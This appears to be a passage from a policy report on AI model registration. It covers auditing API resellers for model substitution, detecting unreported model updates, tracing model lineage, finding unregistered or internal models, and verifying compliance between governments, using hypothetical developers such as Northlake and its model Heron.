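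Suppose an auditor has 500 questions for Heron, and Heron's answers differ from its earlier ones on 20 of them (4%). Because that trial may have understated the true rate by chance, the auditor assumes the rate could be as high as about 6.5%. The auditor would then conclude that a reseller's version was probably not Heron only if its answers differed on at least 43 questions (8.6%).

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, so 50 answers to each of five questions form a recognisable pattern. An audit needs 250 requests, which cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced.

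Zhang and colleagues checked the error rates of two older methods by building six services, three that ran the model they claimed to run and three that ran a substitute. The methods were Gao and colleagues' test and LLMmap, which uses a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to a library of known models.

| Test | Trial | Substitutes or altered models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
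| Gao and colleagues' test | Compressed or watermarked copies of five models | 77.4% (median) | Set at 5% |
| The same test in Zhang and colleagues' trial | Six services with known models | 81.3% | 4.7% |
| LLMmap in Zhang and colleagues' trial | The same six services | 95% | 3% |
| Fang and colleagues' test | 16 commercial services | 155 of 155 | 0 of 16, then 0 of 28 in a later trial |
| Miao and colleagues' test | 16 models in 240 pairings | Over 99.5% of all decisions correct for four models | Set at about 5% |

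The newer results are impressive, but their false-alarm rates are less certain than they look. Fang and colleagues' test could wrongly flag 6.6% of honest services and still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarm in 44 trials. Miao and colleagues' success rate averages 15 dishonest cases and one honest case for each model, so a 5% false-alarm rate would lower it by only 0.3 percentage points.

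Ordinary differences in instructions or settings are a bigger problem. A hospital's supplier might tell Heron to act as a medical assistant or to give short answers. Fang and colleagues ran 30 trials in which the model was the right one but had different instructions or settings. Gao and colleagues' test raised a false alarm in 29 of them and LLMmap in 19. Fang and colleagues' own method raised none, but independent researchers should repeat the comparison. Miao and colleagues' test also wrongly reported a different model at least 99% of the time when they told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly or in lowercase.

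Repeating an audit reduces false alarms that occur by chance, but not those caused by an unusual instruction, because the instruction would affect both audits.

Auditors have found many discrepancies in real services. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 services on six resale platforms, six of which claimed to offer Claude models. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 services from three shadow APIs, and 11 did not match the model they advertised. But in four of those 11 cases, the test identified a more expensive model from the same family. A dishonest seller would have no reason to substitute a more expensive model, so the test may have confused closely related models.

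A service can also perform poorly even when its model matches the advertised one. All three sellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched, but scored about 37% on questions from US medical licensing exams, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A buyer therefore needs to know both which model is behind a service and whether the service still works as expected.

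### Finding changes over time

A registrar could use a cheaper method to notice when a developer updates a model without reporting it. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, and some services reveal the highest of these probabilities. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token in each answer. They found 37 likely changes.

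In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. But only 23% of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned the probabilities the method uses. A change in the host's software or chips can also alter these probabilities, so an alert is only a reason to ask the developer what happened.

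An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can run a better test. Models choose each token partly at random, but the host and auditor can agree to use the same random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens then matched. Their method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Auditors can run their own copies of open-weight models, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents another test for hosts of these models.

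Heron's weights are secret, so someone auditing a reseller would have to use Northlake's own service as the trusted original. The comparison could show that the reseller offered the same model as Northlake, but not that Northlake offered the model it had registered. Sable could record a set of answers while it examined Heron and give them to the registrar, who could then compare Northlake's public service with the version Sable had examined. Collecting a full set for Miao and colleagues' test took 5,000 requests and cost less than a dollar for each of the four models they priced.

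### Does one model derive from another?

If Tern claimed to have trained Osprey Bio from scratch, a registrar would want to know whether the model instead came from Osprey. An inspector with both sets of weights could compare them, because light fine-tuning normally leaves a model's weights close to the original.

A model's answers provide weaker evidence of its origin. When Gao and colleagues measured the statistical distance between the answers of 13 models, models from the same family were usually closer than models of the same size. Their test could also detect that someone had fine-tuned a Llama model, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. But some generations of OpenAI's GPT models were far apart, so models with very different answers may still share a developer. Two companies may also have used similar training data, so a small distance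 does not prove that one model descends from the other.

Distilled models are the hardest case. Heron Mini has its own weights, so comparing its file with Heron's would prove little. Training records would be better evidence, since they should show whether the developer used another model's answers.

### Finding models that nobody registered

Officials can find a model on public sale fairly easily by searching app stores, cloud catalogues and leaderboards. They can also ask app stores to require proof of registration, as some Chinese stores do.

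A registry can also estimate how many models it is missing. Suppose the register contains 45 models that are on sale. A contractor who has not seen it lists 20 models on the market, and 18 of them are in the register. This suggests the register covers about 90% of the market, so the true total is about 50. Two of the five missing models are on the contractor's list, and about three remain unknown. The estimate is reliable only if registered and unregistered models are equally easy for the contractor to find. It does not cover models that companies use only internally.

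Internal models still leave traces in compute records. Suppose Northlake's data centre has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and they average 40% of that speed. Over 200 days they would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Northlake's records account for 3.0 × 10^26, including 2.0 × 10^26 for Heron. The missing 0.5 × 10^26 would be enough to train another model the size of Kestrel.

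But if the chips averaged 35% of their top speed, the total would be only 3.0 × 10^26 and nothing would be missing. Baker and colleagues therefore list better estimates of how efficiently chips do a given job as a research priority. Compute records also cannot show what a model can do, and they are little help with a model like Osprey Bio, which needed hardly any computing.

Employees may know about a hidden model even if it does not appear in the records. If 200 people worked on it and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. With ten people, it would be about 10%. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide. A registrar could make reports more likely by offering a confidential channel and legal protection to staff who use it. Reports can be mistaken or malicious, so officials should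 look for supporting records before they act.

### What could governments check in one another's countries?

Checking a foreign government's compliance is harder, because the government may help conceal a violation. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four parts. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers produced their declared models and outputs in the way they said, and that those models have the required properties, such as acceptable test results. They would also have to account for all the work done in known data centres and make sure nobody was using hidden ones.

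Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts to propose six layers of verification that would be largely independent.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a protected record of the software and models they run | Some features are common, but checking them between rival states raises unsolved security problems |
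| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected record data passing between chips | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs better sensors, methods of analysis and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to introduce |
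| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Fairly simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Each country uses its own agencies to look for violations | Already in use for other purposes |

Governments could therefore start with methods that rely on people and add technical checks later. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well the methods that rely on people would work, since much depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government that uses intelligence may also be unable to show its evidence to others without revealing how it got it. Technical checks could eventually provide evidence that other countries can examine, but they are not yet dependable enough for an agreement between rivals.

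The proposal covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it would include Heron but not Osprey Bio. This narrow scope protects small companies from intrusive checks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could itself expose secrets or concentrate power. They suggest, for example, requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that uses the verification equipment.

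### Would a registered-models-only rule work?

McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly through customers. Businesses would have to confirm that a frontier model was registered before using it, which they could do through a public lookup. Developers that failed to comply could also be fined a percentage of their annual turnover.

The rule would give Northlake a strong reason to register a closed model such as Heron, but the lookup would confirm only Heron's status. A hospital that bought access from a reseller could find Heron in the register and still receive another model. The law should therefore make resellers responsible for supplying the version they name and let the registrar audit them. The hospital should keep a dated record of its lookup, which would protect it if the entry later proved false.

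The lookup could also show how much the registrar had checked. "Registered" might mean only that Northlake had completed the form. Separate marks could show whether officials had confirmed the company's identity, confirmed the compute figure, and confirmed that the public service used the tested version.

The use of shadow APIs suggests that customers won't do these checks unless they are easy. Of the 187 papers that relied on these APIs, 116 had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Researchers have reason to care which model produced their results, yet many used a service that could not prove it. Software that looked up a model automatically would be more reliable than a rule that employees had to remember.

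Revenue is a poor basis for fining developers that earn little or nothing. At 3%, the EU's maximum rate for comparable failings, Northlake would pay $60 million on its revenue of $2 billion. A new laboratory with no revenue would pay nothing, unless the law based the fine on revenue or research spending, whichever was higher.

Open-weight models are easier to look up in one respect, because a business with a copy of Osprey can search for its hash. But if the business fine-tunes Osprey on its own documents, the hash changes and the search finds nothing. Requiring a new registration for every such change would overwhelm the registrar, while accepting the parent's registration would mean Osprey Bio did not need its own. A business could instead record the parent and the changes it made, and register the new model only if the further training used a lot of compute or covered a dangerous field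 such as virology.

The rule could apply to hosting companies and model-sharing sites, which are businesses, but it would not stop private individuals from running Osprey Bio at home. These businesses could check files against a list of suspended hashes before publishing them, although this would find only exact copies.

The plan by McKernon and colleagues would not cover most internal models, because it would require registration before public deployment, and a model that never leaves Northlake has no outside customers to look it up. Lawmakers could require registration before internal use and treat Northlake as a business user of its own models. Enforcement would then depend on staff, embedded evaluators, inspectors and companies that supply computing power. Cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing, so they could notify the registrar when a customer used enough computing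 to train a frontier model. Developers with their own data centres would have to provide comparable records and let inspectors check them.
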